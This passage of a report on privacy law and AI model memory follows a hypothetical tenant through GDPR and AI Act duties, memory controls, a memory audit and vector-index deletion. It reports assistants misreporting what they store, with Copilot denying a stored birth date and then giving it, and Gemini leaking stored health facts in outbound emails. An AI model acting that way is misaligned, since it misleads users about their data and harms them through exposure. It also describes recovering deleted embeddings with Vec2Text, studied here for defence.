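The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is more concerned with what happens when a memory is wrong. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, it reports a warning from the people it consulted that one inaccurate entry can affect many decisions. In its example, a lettings company's agent judges a prospective tenant's reliability from incorrect information. A more autonomous agent might draw on many more sources and add inferences, which would make both the error and its effects hard to find. The ICO also notes that an agent can infer health data that its task does not require,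 as Mara's assistant did with "Limited mobility". An organisation should check for this beforehand and either meet the stricter conditions for such data or restrict the inferences. The ICO doubts that explicit consent will work unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the service also works without the sensitive data.

The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) gives an example of a correction that blocks a false output without fixing its source. An employee complains that an EU institution's chatbot gives a false account of their career. The institution finds no such error in its databases and says it cannot correct anything. When the employee sends the full chat, the institution reproduces the problem and adds an instruction that stops the chatbot from repeating the claim. This is a reasonable response when the error comes from the model's weights. It would be a poor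 response to a false entry in agent memory, because the association can correct the entry itself, and an uncorrected entry could still feed into new summaries.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) treats memory and retrieval as risks of the whole system, which an operator has to assess separately from the model's risks. Under the guidelines, carrying out an impact assessment does not by itself legitimise a project, and the operator should redesign or abandon the system if the safeguards are not enough.

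### Which texts are binding

The GDPR binds the association directly, and national courts and authorities must follow the Court's interpretation of it, but all the guidance above is advisory. The Datenschutzkonferenz cannot issue orders, though its members can, as can the AEPD within Spain. An operator that departs from their advice may well have to explain its decision to the same officials after a complaint.

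The EDPS wrote its orientations only for EU institutions, but they are useful to others because the regulation for those institutions defines the main roles as the GDPR does. The ICO, which supervises the UK's own version of the GDPR, describes risks in its report and says that guidance on agents is still to come. The Council of Europe, which is not an EU body, has drafted guidelines that interpret Convention 108+, a data protection treaty between states. They would not create new obligations even if adopted. The treaty's committee discussed the draft in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting. The committee planned to adopt the guidelines in November, according to PPC Land's September article *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*.

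### Who is controller and who is processor

The association is the controller because it decides to give tenants an assistant and sets what the assistant may remember and for how long. It remains the controller if it lets the model select which facts to save, because it chose that arrangement. The ICO rejects any attempt to blame the agent, which has no legal personality.

A supplier's role is harder to determine. The EDPS describes a case in which one EU institution builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model and sells it to a second institution. The buyer loads its own staff data and writes the prompts, and the seller has no access to either. The buyer is the controller for its use of the tool, and the seller is a separate controller for the development work only. If the two had designed the tool together for a shared purpose and both supplied data, they would be joint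 controllers for the development stage and would need an agreement dividing their duties.

**The model provider** is normally a processor when it uses Mara's enlarged prompt only to return an answer. It is a controller for the training of its own model. If it also trains on her prompt for its own benefit, it becomes a controller for that use, and the association needs a legal basis for handing the data over. The AEPD tells controllers to check the terms of service for such reuse, whether for retraining, security or any other purpose.

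The EDPS suggests in a footnote that responsibility for an output depends on where it came from. The system's user may be responsible for inferences drawn from personal data in the prompt, and the provider for what stems from the original training data. Under this approach, the association is responsible for a false statement based on Mara's stored profile. Responsibility for an answer that mixes her profile with something in the model's weights would be much harder to assign, especially if nobody can see the link between them.

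**The memory service** is neither a controller nor a processor if it only supplies software that the association runs on its own servers. If it hosts the memories, it is usually a processor. Its role is harder to determine if it decides what the software extracts and how long the data is kept, because the EDPS counts the type of data and the duration among the essential decisions that belong to a controller. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on the two roles allow a processor to offer a standard service if the customer gets a detailed description and actively approves it. An association that carelessly accepts the default settings without reading them is therefore still the controller. A service that combined tenants' memories from several landlords to build its own product would also be a controller.

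**The index host** is a processor for the association, or a sub-processor if the memory service hired it. The association should insist on a contract even if the host cites *EDPS v SRB* to argue that embeddings are not personal data when the host holds them.

Article 28 of the GDPR sets out what such a contract must contain. The supplier must follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, get permission before using sub-processors, and help with requests like Mara's. It must also allow audits and delete or return the data when the service ends. If a supplier breaches the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself, it is treated as a controller for that processing, even if the contract describes it as a processor.

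When an agent looks up a bus timetable without sending anything that identifies a user, the AEPD considers the timetable service neither a controller nor a processor. A service that links requests to a user to remember the context is a processor, even if each request is harmless. If the assistant forwards Mara's application to the city's housing office, the office is a controller in its own right because it decides on the application under its own powers.

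The answer would also change if Mara had told her own consumer chatbot about the operation. The company behind the chatbot decides how its memory works, so it would be the controller, and the association would not be involved.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they hold personal data, and the Datenschutzkonferenz classes RAG systems as AI systems under the Act. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have one developed and offer or run it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. The EDPS warns that these roles do not correspond to controller and processor. An association that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own name can be both provider and deployer. The company that made the underlying model has separate duties as a model provider.

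Most of the duties that could apply to a store apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance, and the Act's recitals mention housing assistance. An assistant that answers questions about repairs and vacancies probably falls outside this category, but one that ranks applicants for social housing on a city's behalf probably falls within it, and "Limited mobility" could then affect who gets a flat.

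The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, Parliament and Council agreed that the Digital Omnibus on AI would postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public assistance and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since the original date has passed, an operator relying on the later dates should confirm them in the Official Journal.

| AI Act duty | Article | Applies from | How it can reach a store |
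|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | 5 | 2 February 2025 | A memory could rate tenants' behaviour and lead to unfair treatment in unrelated matters |
| Documentation for general-purpose models | 53 | 2 August 2025 | It tells the association what the model can and cannot do with retrieved text |
| Accuracy and security of high-risk systems | 15 | 2 December 2027 | The provider must guard against faults, attacks and harmful feedback loops |
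| Written agreement with suppliers | 25 | 2 December 2027 | It can cover a memory service or index host, with an exception for some open-source tools |
| Relevant and representative input data | 26 | 2 December 2027 | Retrieved text is input data, as far as the deployer controls it |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 27 | 2 December 2027 | Public bodies and private providers of public services must consider the effects of stored profiles |

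Article 26 is the closest fit because it covers input data, which the Act defines as data that a system receives or acquires and bases its output on. A retrieved chunk meets that definition. Article 10's detailed data-quality rules cover training, validation and testing data, so they would apply to the association's saved chats only if it used them for one of those purposes.

It is less clear whether Article 15's rule on feedback loops covers agent memory. The rule's purpose favours including it, because the rule addresses biased outputs that become input for later ones, and this happens when a model writes summaries and reads them back. But the rule applies to systems that "continue to learn" after release, and an agent with fixed weights arguably learns nothing, so an operator cannot be sure that a court would include memory. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs.

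Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty applies to Mara's assistant even if it is not high-risk.

### Duties for Mara's copies

The table applies to an association in the EU that uses a hosted model, a memory service and an index host as processors. Article numbers refer to the GDPR unless the row names the AI Act. Most of the GDPR article numbers are the same in UK law, but the AI Act would not normally apply to a British association.

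| Duty | Article | Responsible party | Store or copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a legal basis, and a further condition for health data | 6 and 9 | Association | All eight copies |
| Tell Mara what it keeps, why, for how long and who receives it | 13 | Association | All eight, including notes that the model writes |
| Keep data accurate and correct it on request | 5 and 16 | Association, with the memory service's help | Above all the extracted fact, weekly summary and profile entry |
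| Keep only what is necessary, for no longer than necessary | 5 and 25 | Association sets the limits, and suppliers apply them | All eight, including the cached answer, log line and backup |
| Give Mara a copy of her data | 15 | Association, with its suppliers' help | Every store that holds data about her |
| Erase data when the law requires it, and tell recipients | 17 and 19 | Association decides, and suppliers delete on its instructions | Every copy within the request, including the embedding |
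| Sign a processing contract | 28 | Association and each supplier | Whatever the supplier stores or receives |
| Keep a record of processing | 30 | Association and suppliers, each for its own part | An entry covering the assistant and its stores |
| Protect the data | 32 | Association and suppliers | All eight copies |
| Report a data breach | 33 and 34 | Supplier alerts the association, which normally has 72 hours to notify the authority if there is a risk to people | Whichever store the breach affects |
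| Assess the impact before starting, if the risk is likely to be high | 35 | Association | The whole assistant, with health data in memory a strong reason to do it |
| Use relevant input data, if the assistant is high-risk | AI Act, 26 | Association as deployer, from 2 December 2027 | Document index and agent memory |

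## Limiting what an assistant remembers and showing it to the user

Keeping personal data out of an assistant's memory is easier than finding and deleting every copy later. The operator decides whether memory is on by default, who chooses what to save, which subjects to exclude, how long entries last and which tasks can use them. Most restrictions that protect the user also make the assistant a little less useful.

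### Choices at the moment of saving

If memory is off by default, many tenants will never turn it on, and Mara would have to mention the ground floor every time she asks about flats. If it is on by default, the assistant builds profiles of people who have never opened the settings. Google turned the setting on by default when it introduced Gemini's memory of past chats to everyone in Canada. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives consent as the legal basis for memory in the EU and the UK. A controller that relies on consent in the EU cannot turn memory on by default, because the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (C-673/17, 2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.

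Saving only on request gives users the most control, but they rarely ask. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that users had explicitly requested only 84 of 2,050 ChatGPT memories. People would probably ask more often if the system saved nothing by itself, but it would still remember far less. As a compromise, the software could show Mara a proposed entry and save it only if she agrees, which protects her but interrupts her.

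An operator can also exclude whole subjects, such as health, but users then have to repeat themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes an opt-in for users who are tired of explaining such things again. Exclusion also depends on recognising the subject. Software can easily spot a card number, but it may miss a health detail such as "I can't manage stairs until June", which contains no medical term.

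An expiry date would have prevented the assistant from hiding upper-floor flats after Mara recovered. The same rule would annoy a tenant who always uses a wheelchair, because they would have to confirm it every few months. Separating memories by purpose also causes some repetition. If the repairs service cannot read what Mara told the lettings service, she has to explain again that she needs time to reach the door.

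The association could combine these measures by leaving memory off until Mara turns it on, then proposing the entry "Ground-floor flats only, until 1 June" for use only in lettings. The entry is still best treated as health data, but it does not mention the operation and has an end date.

### Controls in the main assistants

| Assistant | What it may save | What the user can see | How to remove something |
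|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Details the user asks it to save and others the system selects, including sensitive ones | A summary that may omit details, and sometimes the sources behind an answer | Delete the saved memory, the chat and any other source that contains it |
| Claude | Everyday context, with health, beliefs and similar topics only if the user opts in | Entries listed by topic | Delete the entry, because deleting the chat does not remove it |
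| Gemini | Insights from past chats, including sensitive ones | A summary, introduced in November 2026 | Delete the chat, or the item in the summary |
| Copilot | Key details and preferences from chats | A list of saved memories | Delete the entry, because turning memory off does not remove it |

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, so a user may have to delete one fact in several places. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the option "Don't mention this again" makes a fact come up less often but does not delete its source. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Users can avoid creating memories by using a temporary chat.

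Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists information that Claude never saves, even on request: government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. Users can turn memory off for a single chat before they send the first message. If they group chats into projects, Claude cannot use one project's memory in another, but it can use that memory in ordinary chats unless the user separates the project from them. If an organisation sets a retention period for chats, Claude deletes memories that nobody has updated for that long.

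Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Gemini's memory of past chats reached free users outside Europe in February (9to5Google, 2026), but a summary page listing what it remembers came later. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes the summary as a single window for checking and removing details. It is officially for adults in the US on paid plans, although *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked on a free account outside the US.

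Microsoft says it may use Copilot's saved memories and past chats to personalise advertisements unless the user turns that off separately. Users may not expect their memories to be used this way.

The effect of turning memory off can change within months. In August 2026, when an organisation turned memory off, Anthropic deleted all its members' memories. By November, Anthropic kept them, and members could neither view nor delete them until the organisation turned memory back on. Microsoft says the older Copilot app forgot its memories when a user turned personalisation off, but the version released in August keeps them. In Copilot for Microsoft 365, the same action deletes inferences from past chats, but Microsoft restores them if the user turns the setting back on within 30 days. A housing association that gives its staff one of these products should therefore repeat its checks after each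 update.

### Who starts a ChatGPT memory

The widely cited figure that users do not initiate 96% of ChatGPT's memories is based on the 84 requests that Dash and colleagues counted. Eighty users, mostly in the US and Europe, obtained copies of their data under the GDPR and gave them to the researchers. The copies included messages from the internal tool that writes memories. The researchers traced each memory back to the user's preceding message and searched that message for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "save".

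Keyword matching can miss requests, because people can ask for a memory without using any of the listed terms, and those terms are in English although most participants lived in Europe. But the share is high enough that a moderate number of missed requests would not change the conclusion. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a larger study, found almost the same share, with 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates starting automatically. Both figures cover only ChatGPT, and neither shows whether users objected to what it saved.

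Dash and colleagues also had a language model classify the memories. It found health information in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy at the time was to save sensitive facts only on request. About half of all memories described the user's mental life, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. These percentages are rough, because the model's labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. Its estimate that 28% of memories contained personal data is also too low legally, because every memory kept under a user's account counts as personal data.

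### An audit of five memories

A memory page gives users little control if it is incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how complete these pages were on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes in 11 categories, from favourite food to passport number and date of surgery. In June and July 2026, the researchers used software to run about 3,800 sessions with the five assistants through the companies' websites.

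To simulate ordinary disclosure, the researchers had a language model write chats in which the invented person mentioned these facts while asking for help with everyday tasks, such as drafting an email. The person never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the saved memories, and looked for each fact by reading the memory page, asking "What do you remember about me?", and asking about each attribute by name. A fact counted as stored if any of these methods revealed it at least once.

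The table gives the share of the 83 attributes found. Replika's two totals are worked out from the published averages.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any method | Any method, after pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | about 59% | about 47% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% | 65.1% |
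| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% | 47.0% |

On average, specific questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more than the memory page did. Gemini and Copilot account for about three fifths of that gap because their pages showed nothing, though Gemini has since gained its summary. ChatGPT's page showed 33 of the 67 attributes the audit found. For Claude, the audit found 26 attributes. The page showed 21 of them, and specific questions also revealed 21, but not all the same ones.

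The missing facts may have been in a hidden memory or in chats that the company had not finished deleting. The audit cannot show which, but either way the page would have misled users about what the assistant could still use.

### Pasted text and an email

People often paste emails and notes into an assistant, and these may contain the word "remember". Jarin and colleagues simulated this with text containing the invented person's details and such a cue, followed by an ordinary request, for example to summarise the text. The share of details stored was higher than after ordinary chats by 25 percentage points for Copilot, 16 for Claude and 11 for Gemini, but lower for Replika (last column of the table). Claude stored half of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, whereas it had stored none after ordinary chats.

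The cue may not explain the whole increase, because a pasted text also states many facts close together, whereas the ordinary chats spread them over 10 to 14 turns. The researchers did not test pasted text without the cue. The result still shows that an assistant can save sensitive facts from a document the user only wanted summarised.

In a separate test, Gemini sent emails to an outside recipient. An email counted as a leak if it contained a stored fact that nobody had mentioned in the current chat. Leaks occurred in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) leaked at least once, including a home address and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. Only 10% of identifiers leaked.

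The researchers supplied the prompts, and some were adversarial, so the figure does not estimate how often everyday emails leak. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants did not complete such tasks on their own. The same kind of failure could affect Mara if the association's assistant mentioned her back operation when writing to a plumber about her tap.

### What remained after deletion

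Finally, the researchers deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, kept the accounts open and waited 48 hours. They used the products' own delete controls for ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Gemini's option for deleting memories was unavailable, so they could only delete its chats. The study doesn't describe the steps for Replika.

The next table shows how often a specific question produced the correct fact, first with the saved memories and then without them. Its figures are lower than the shares of attributes above because it counts answers. The earlier Replika figures again come from the averages.

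| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

After ordinary chats, deletion eliminated almost all of Claude's and Gemini's correct answers, about a quarter of ChatGPT's and hardly any of Copilot's. But deletion removed nearly all the pasted facts from Copilot. A fault or delay on some Copilot accounts would explain that difference better than a general failure to delete. Gemini's 0.0% applies only to specific questions, and adversarial prompts still produced the correct fact in 2.9% of answers.

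The 48-hour wait also limits what the test can show, because OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete information derived from past chats once a user turns that feature off. A fact that ChatGPT repeats after two days might be gone after five weeks. The user would still have good reason to complain if ChatGPT kept using it in the meantime.

Some correct answers could be guesses. Jarin and colleagues reduced this risk by inventing rare values and using GPT-2, an older language model, to check that they were hard to predict. This works well for a passport number but less well for gender or marital status, which have few possible values. They reported no control account that had never received the facts, so it is unknown how often each assistant would have guessed correctly. But guessing can hardly explain all of ChatGPT's answers after deletion, because they included details as specific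 as ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa.

Testing with two invented people is enough to show that these products kept and repeated facts that their memory pages omitted, but not to estimate how often this happens to real users. Each person disclosed most categories in a single chat, so an assistant that skipped one chat could lose a whole category, which means the 83 attributes are not independent tests. The gap between ChatGPT's 80.7% and Claude's 31.3% is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between Gemini and Claude could easily be chance.

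The results also describe free accounts as they were in June and July 2026. Microsoft released its new Copilot app in August, and Anthropic had moved its users to a new memory design by then, so both companies' current products need another audit.

### Answering Mara's access request

If Mara asks what the association holds about her, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her data. The association must also tell her why it uses the data, how long it will keep it, who has received it and how she can have it corrected or erased. It normally has one month to reply. In 2023 the Court of Justice held (C-487/21) that the copy must faithfully and intelligibly reproduce all the person's data. Earlier that year it held (C-154/21) that people can normally insist on the names of the recipients, so the association's reply should name the memory service, the index host and the model provider.

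Asking the assistant what it remembers about Mara would not produce a full answer. In the audit, ChatGPT's reply to that question contained 26 of the 67 attributes it had stored. Copilot replied that it had not stored a date of birth, but gave it in response to a different prompt. The association therefore has to search each store directly, by Mara's account number rather than by keyword, and its suppliers must search the stores they run.

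| Copy | What Mara should receive |
|---|---|
| Message | Her exact words and the date |
| Chunk with its embedding | The text, the list of numbers as a file, and a sentence explaining what the numbers are for |
| Extracted fact | "Mara needs a ground-floor flat", with its date and the message behind it |
| Weekly summary | The full text |
| Profile entry | "Limited mobility, ground floor only", marked as the model's inference |
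| Cached answer | The stored question and answer, and when they expire |
| Log line | Her request, the notes the software added to it, and the purpose of the log |
| Backup | Anything about her that the other stores no longer hold, and the date the backup expires |

The association cannot leave out the profile entry just because a model wrote it, and Mara can hardly correct it if she doesn't know it exists. Google likewise lists chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the data it holds about Gemini users.

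Article 15 also requires disclosure of any available information about the source of data that did not come from the person herself. Mara never wrote "limited mobility", so the association should explain how the assistant arrived at it. A useful explanation would be: "The assistant wrote this on 14 March from a weekly summary, which was based on your message about your back operation. It uses the entry to choose which flats to show you."

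The association should also list Mara's memories separately and in plain language, with the inferences marked. In the ChatGPT data that Dash and colleagues received, the memories were inside the chat file, and the researchers found them by searching for an internal phrase, "model set context updated", which few tenants would know to do.

Mara's log lines may contain text about other people, such as a neighbour's complaint that the search retrieved. The right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, so the association should remove the neighbour's details and send the rest. It should also confirm that the request comes from Mara before it sends her health data, for instance by asking her to log in to her tenant account.

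If the assistant ranks applicants for flats as well as showing them, Mara may be entitled to more. When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15 requires meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) that providing a complex formula is not enough and that the person must be able to understand how the system used their data. The association would have to explain, for example, that "Limited mobility" had removed her from the list for a second-floor flat.

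## Deleting a record from a vector index

After reading the association's copy of her data, Mara asks it to erase the chunk about her back operation, which is stored with its embedding in the index of old chats. An employee looks up the chunk's ID and calls the vector database's delete function. Searches no longer return the chunk, but in many databases the embedding stays in the index file because the function only marks the record as deleted, which is called soft deletion. Whether soft deletion is enough depends on when the software permanently removes the data and who could read the file until then.

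### Why databases only mark the record

An HNSW search follows links from one embedding to the next. Suppose Mara's chunk is the main connection between a group of chunks about flats and a group about hospital stays. If the software deleted it outright, a search that starts in the flats group might never reach the hospital group. To remove it cleanly, the software would have to find every embedding that links to hers and give each one a new neighbour while other tenants are searching. Marking the record as deleted takes almost no time, and searches still pass through her embedding but leave it out of the results.

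*Ghost Vectors* compared soft deletion with real removal in an index of 1,000 embeddings. Searches averaged 672.7 comparisons both before and after the researchers soft-deleted 50 embeddings, and 669.9 after they actually removed them. The two methods also produced different nearest neighbours 95% of the time. The researchers aimed every search close to a deleted embedding, though, so ordinary questions would show a smaller effect.

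Keyword search engines have a similar problem. Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents* explains that Lucene, a widely used open-source engine, writes its index structures once, and that changing them for every deletion would be far too inefficient. Lucene handles an update as a deletion followed by an addition. In a store that works this way, correcting Mara's profile entry or overwriting it with blanks would leave the old version on disk.

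### When the data leaves the disk

To remove marked records, the software copies the live ones into a new file, builds new links between them and switches searches to that file. Engineers call this compaction when it covers part of an index and a rebuild when it covers all of it. The conditions that trigger either process vary by product.

Qdrant's *Optimizer* describes a database that divides a collection into segments and rebuilds a segment once enough of its records are marked as deleted. In the sample configuration, this happens when more than 20% of a segment's records are marked, and never in a segment with fewer than 1,000 records. A segment of 10,000 records would need more than 2,000 deletions. If tenants' requests removed 200 records a year, Mara's embedding could stay for ten years, unless routine deletions reached the threshold sooner or something else triggered a rebuild.

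Any rebuild drops the records marked as deleted. When an operator changes the HNSW settings, Qdrant rebuilds every segment that still has the old ones. An operator could therefore force the removal by making a small change to a setting, though rebuilding a large collection would take a lot of computing.

Weaviate, another vector database, is quicker by default. According to Weaviate's *Vector index*, it cleans deletion marks out of its HNSW index every 300 seconds. Operators of very large indexes can set a minimum number of deletions per cleanup, and Weaviate suggests one million as a starting point for 300 million objects. With that setting, the mark for a single deletion could stay in the index for a long time.

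Disk use is a poor measure of how much data has been deleted. The Weaviate user afstkla reported in *Volume and objects size going up instead of down* that disk use had not fallen after over half of the stored objects were deleted. A forum member replied that compaction should free the space, but afstkla answered that disk use was still about the same more than 48 hours after the deletion.

Chroma requires more attention from its operator. Chroma's *Vacuum* describes a command that shrinks the database and blocks all reads and writes while it runs. The advice that it "does not need to be run regularly" is about size and speed. Chroma keeps records in an SQLite file beside the vector index, and SQLite vacuums a file by copying its contents to a temporary file and overwriting the original. The command should therefore remove deleted text from the SQLite file, but nothing in Chroma's description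 suggests that it rebuilds the vector index.

The Chroma Cookbook's *Maintenance* describes a separate tool that rebuilds the index. By default, the tool keeps a backup of the old index, which still contains Mara's embedding, so an operator who rebuilds to erase data has to turn off the backup or delete it afterwards. The tool can also clean the write-ahead log, a list of recent changes that the database keeps in case of a crash. Recent versions of Chroma prune this log automatically unless the operator has disabled this. The Cookbook's examples use version 0.6.2, so operators should check that the tool works with their version.

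In other systems, removal depends on later activity. *Removing items from k-NN index*, a question on the OpenSearch forum, mentions that hnswlib, the library Chroma uses, has been able to replace deleted records with new ones since version 0.7. Mara's embedding would then disappear only when a new record replaced it. Oracle automatically rebuilds its HNSW index once changes reach a certain percentage, and saves a full copy of each new graph to disk. The operator therefore also has to find out how long Oracle keeps the older copies.

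### What someone could recover from the index file

*Ghost Vectors* tested three products by loading 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each and deleting 10% of them. It assumes an attacker who can read the raw files, such as a dishonest administrator or someone with a leaked backup. An outsider who can only chat with the assistant could not read them.

ChromaDB gives the clearest result. Its normal interface returned nothing for the deleted records, but a function of the underlying library returned all 500 embeddings, practically identical to the originals. The FAISS search library also returned everything, which is less surprising because the researchers used a type of FAISS index that has no delete function and only kept a list of which records counted as deleted.

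The result for Weaviate is weak evidence. The researchers could not read its file format, so they inferred that the embeddings were still there because the files had grown from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. But adding deletion marks also makes files grow, and the paper does not report waiting for a cleanup. The version tested, 1.26.6, is also many releases behind the current documentation, which covers 1.40 and later.

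The researchers then ran a ready-made version of Vec2Text on the recovered embeddings. The table shows how much the reconstructions overlapped with the originals, measured by ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Deleted material | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages from ChromaDB | 0.207 |
| Wikipedia passages from FAISS | 0.167 |
| 98 biographies of living people | 0.185 |
| 1,000 invented patient records | 0.085 |
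| Real intensive-care notes | 0.005 |
| Real intensive-care notes, after further training of the attack | 0.232, on the records retained for this test |
| Text embedded with an OpenAI model | 0.020 |
| Wikipedia embeddings reduced to noise | about 0.073 |

The last row is the best baseline for the Wikipedia results. When the researchers added so much noise that an embedding no longer resembled the original, Vec2Text still produced fluent general text, which shared some words with the passage by chance. Chance therefore probably accounts for about a third of the 0.207. The paper instead compares its results with encrypted embeddings, which scored zero. That baseline is too low because encrypted bytes often make no sense as numbers, so the attack probably had no usable input and produced no text that could match.

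The attack recovered 46.4% of locations and 44.7% of affiliations, such as nationalities, from the biographies, in addition to the 25.5% of people's names mentioned earlier. Common countries and nationalities are easy to guess, so the rate for names is more informative. The test used only 98 biographies, so the true rate for names in similar texts could be roughly 18% to 35%. Most of each reconstruction was wrong. On BERTScore, which compares meaning, the reconstructed biographies scored 0.585, slightly below the 0.606 the researchers measured for unrelated Wikipedia phrases.

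Two further checks suggest that the names came from the embeddings. The researchers picked the 50 deleted records whose names and places were least likely to appear elsewhere in the database, and the attack identified something from nine of them. They also ran the attack on 200 vectors of pure noise, and 42% of the outputs contained a person's name, but none matched a patient in their invented records. On the real embeddings of those records, the attack found the right surname 49.9% of the time even though the overall overlap was only 0.085, so a serious leak can occur even when the overlap score is low.

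The 73.4% recovery rate for gender is less impressive, since random guessing would be right for about half of the patients. The attack recovered no dates of birth or record numbers.

Other tests of Vec2Text did much better on both hospital notes and OpenAI embeddings, so the poor results for these are not a reliable limit. Mara's chunk is also easier to recover than the 512-character Wikipedia passages because it is much shorter. Compressing the index would not protect her much, since the overlap score was still 93% of the original with the most common method. The recovery rates are of little use for estimating her own risk, but the ChromaDB test shows that a deleted embedding can remain intact on disk.

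An attacker who has the files may not need to invert the embedding. The researchers note that SQLite's ordinary delete command leaves data in unused parts of the file. They were concerned about encryption keys, but if the database keeps a chunk's text in SQLite, that text is also left behind and can be read directly.

### Rebuilding or destroying a key

An operator can rebuild the index or make the embedding unreadable by encrypting it and destroying the key, which is known as cryptographic erasure. *Ghost Vectors* proposes a version called Epoch Key Rotation, in which every user has a key. When a user asks for erasure, the software encrypts all their embeddings, destroys the key and creates a new one for later records. The researchers compared four methods on the same 500 deleted passages, measuring search quality as the share of the ten correct results that a search still finds.

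| Method | Time | Overlap recovered | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | About 0 ms | 0.207 | 100% |
| Full rebuild | 2,250 ms | 0.207, from a copy made before the rebuild | 100% |
| Encrypting each record and discarding its key | 8 ms | 0.000 | 90.4% |
| Destroying one key per user | 2.5 ms | 0.000 | 90.4% |

The comparison is unfair to rebuilding, which scored 0.207 on the assumption that the attacker had copied the file beforehand, while the encryption methods scored 0.000 on the assumption that nobody had. The researchers admit in their limitations that an embedding copied before encryption stays readable. Against the same attacker, rebuilding and encryption would both fail if the file had been copied beforehand and both succeed if it had not.

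Speed hardly matters here either, because a two-second rebuild is no burden when deletion requests arrive a few times a year. The published figures imply that rebuilding an index of 100,000 records would take roughly half a minute. Collections of many millions take long enough that rebuilding on a fixed schedule makes more sense than rebuilding after every request.

Unlike rebuilding, encryption leaves the scrambled embeddings in the graph, and searches get worse as their share grows. The researchers recommend physically removing them from time to time, so an operator that uses encryption still needs rebuilds.

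Mara still rents her flat and wants only one chunk erased. With a single key per user, destroying her key would make all her embeddings unreadable, including those about her repairs. One key per record fits her request better, and the difference of 5.5 milliseconds is trivial. A key could also cover a record together with the text a model derived from it.

Whichever key the association uses, it has to encrypt the chunk's text as well as its embedding, because encrypting only the embedding would leave the text readable. It also has to store its keys separately from the database and its backups. The researchers recommend special hardware or a separate key service for this.

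Epoch Key Rotation also produces a signed record, which the paper calls a cryptographic proof. The operator signs a hash of the user's number, the numbers of the old and new keys, and the time. Anyone can later check that the operator signed the record and that nobody has altered it. The signature cannot prove that every copy of the old key has been destroyed.

### Why a rebuild leaves old backups as they were

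A rebuild replaces only the index file in use. Last night's backup is a separate file, probably stored elsewhere, and it still holds Mara's chunk as a live record. If the association restores the backup after a server failure, the assistant will find the chunk again.

Backups made between the deletion and compaction can also contain the embedding, so the waiting time starts when compaction removes it from the index. If compaction happens three weeks after the deletion and the association keeps each backup for 30 days, the last copy disappears 51 days after the deletion.

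Destroying a key can make a chunk unreadable in every backup at once, but only if the software encrypted the chunk before first writing it to disk. Epoch Key Rotation, as the paper describes it, encrypts the embeddings only when the deletion request arrives, so earlier backups still hold them unencrypted. Encrypting from the start takes more work, because the software must decrypt the embeddings in memory to compare them with a question.

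### Whether soft deletion counts as erasure

The Datenschutzkonferenz expects deletion from a vector database to be straightforward because each entry has its own address. The address is enough to find Mara's chunk and keep it out of answers, but the guidance does not distinguish between marking an entry as deleted and removing it from the disk. The Datenschutzkonferenz also tells controllers to remove the data from the reference documents. Otherwise, the next indexing run would recreate the chunk.

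Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" when one of its grounds applies, but doesn't define erasure technically. *Ghost Vectors* cites EDPB guidelines as requiring erasure to be verifiable and irreversible and to cover backups. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) contain no such rule. They deal only with requests to remove links from search engines, and they explain that the data normally stays in the search engine's index and cache afterwards, with full erasure required only in exceptional cases. Someone who applied these guidelines to Mara's chunk could use them to defend soft deletion.

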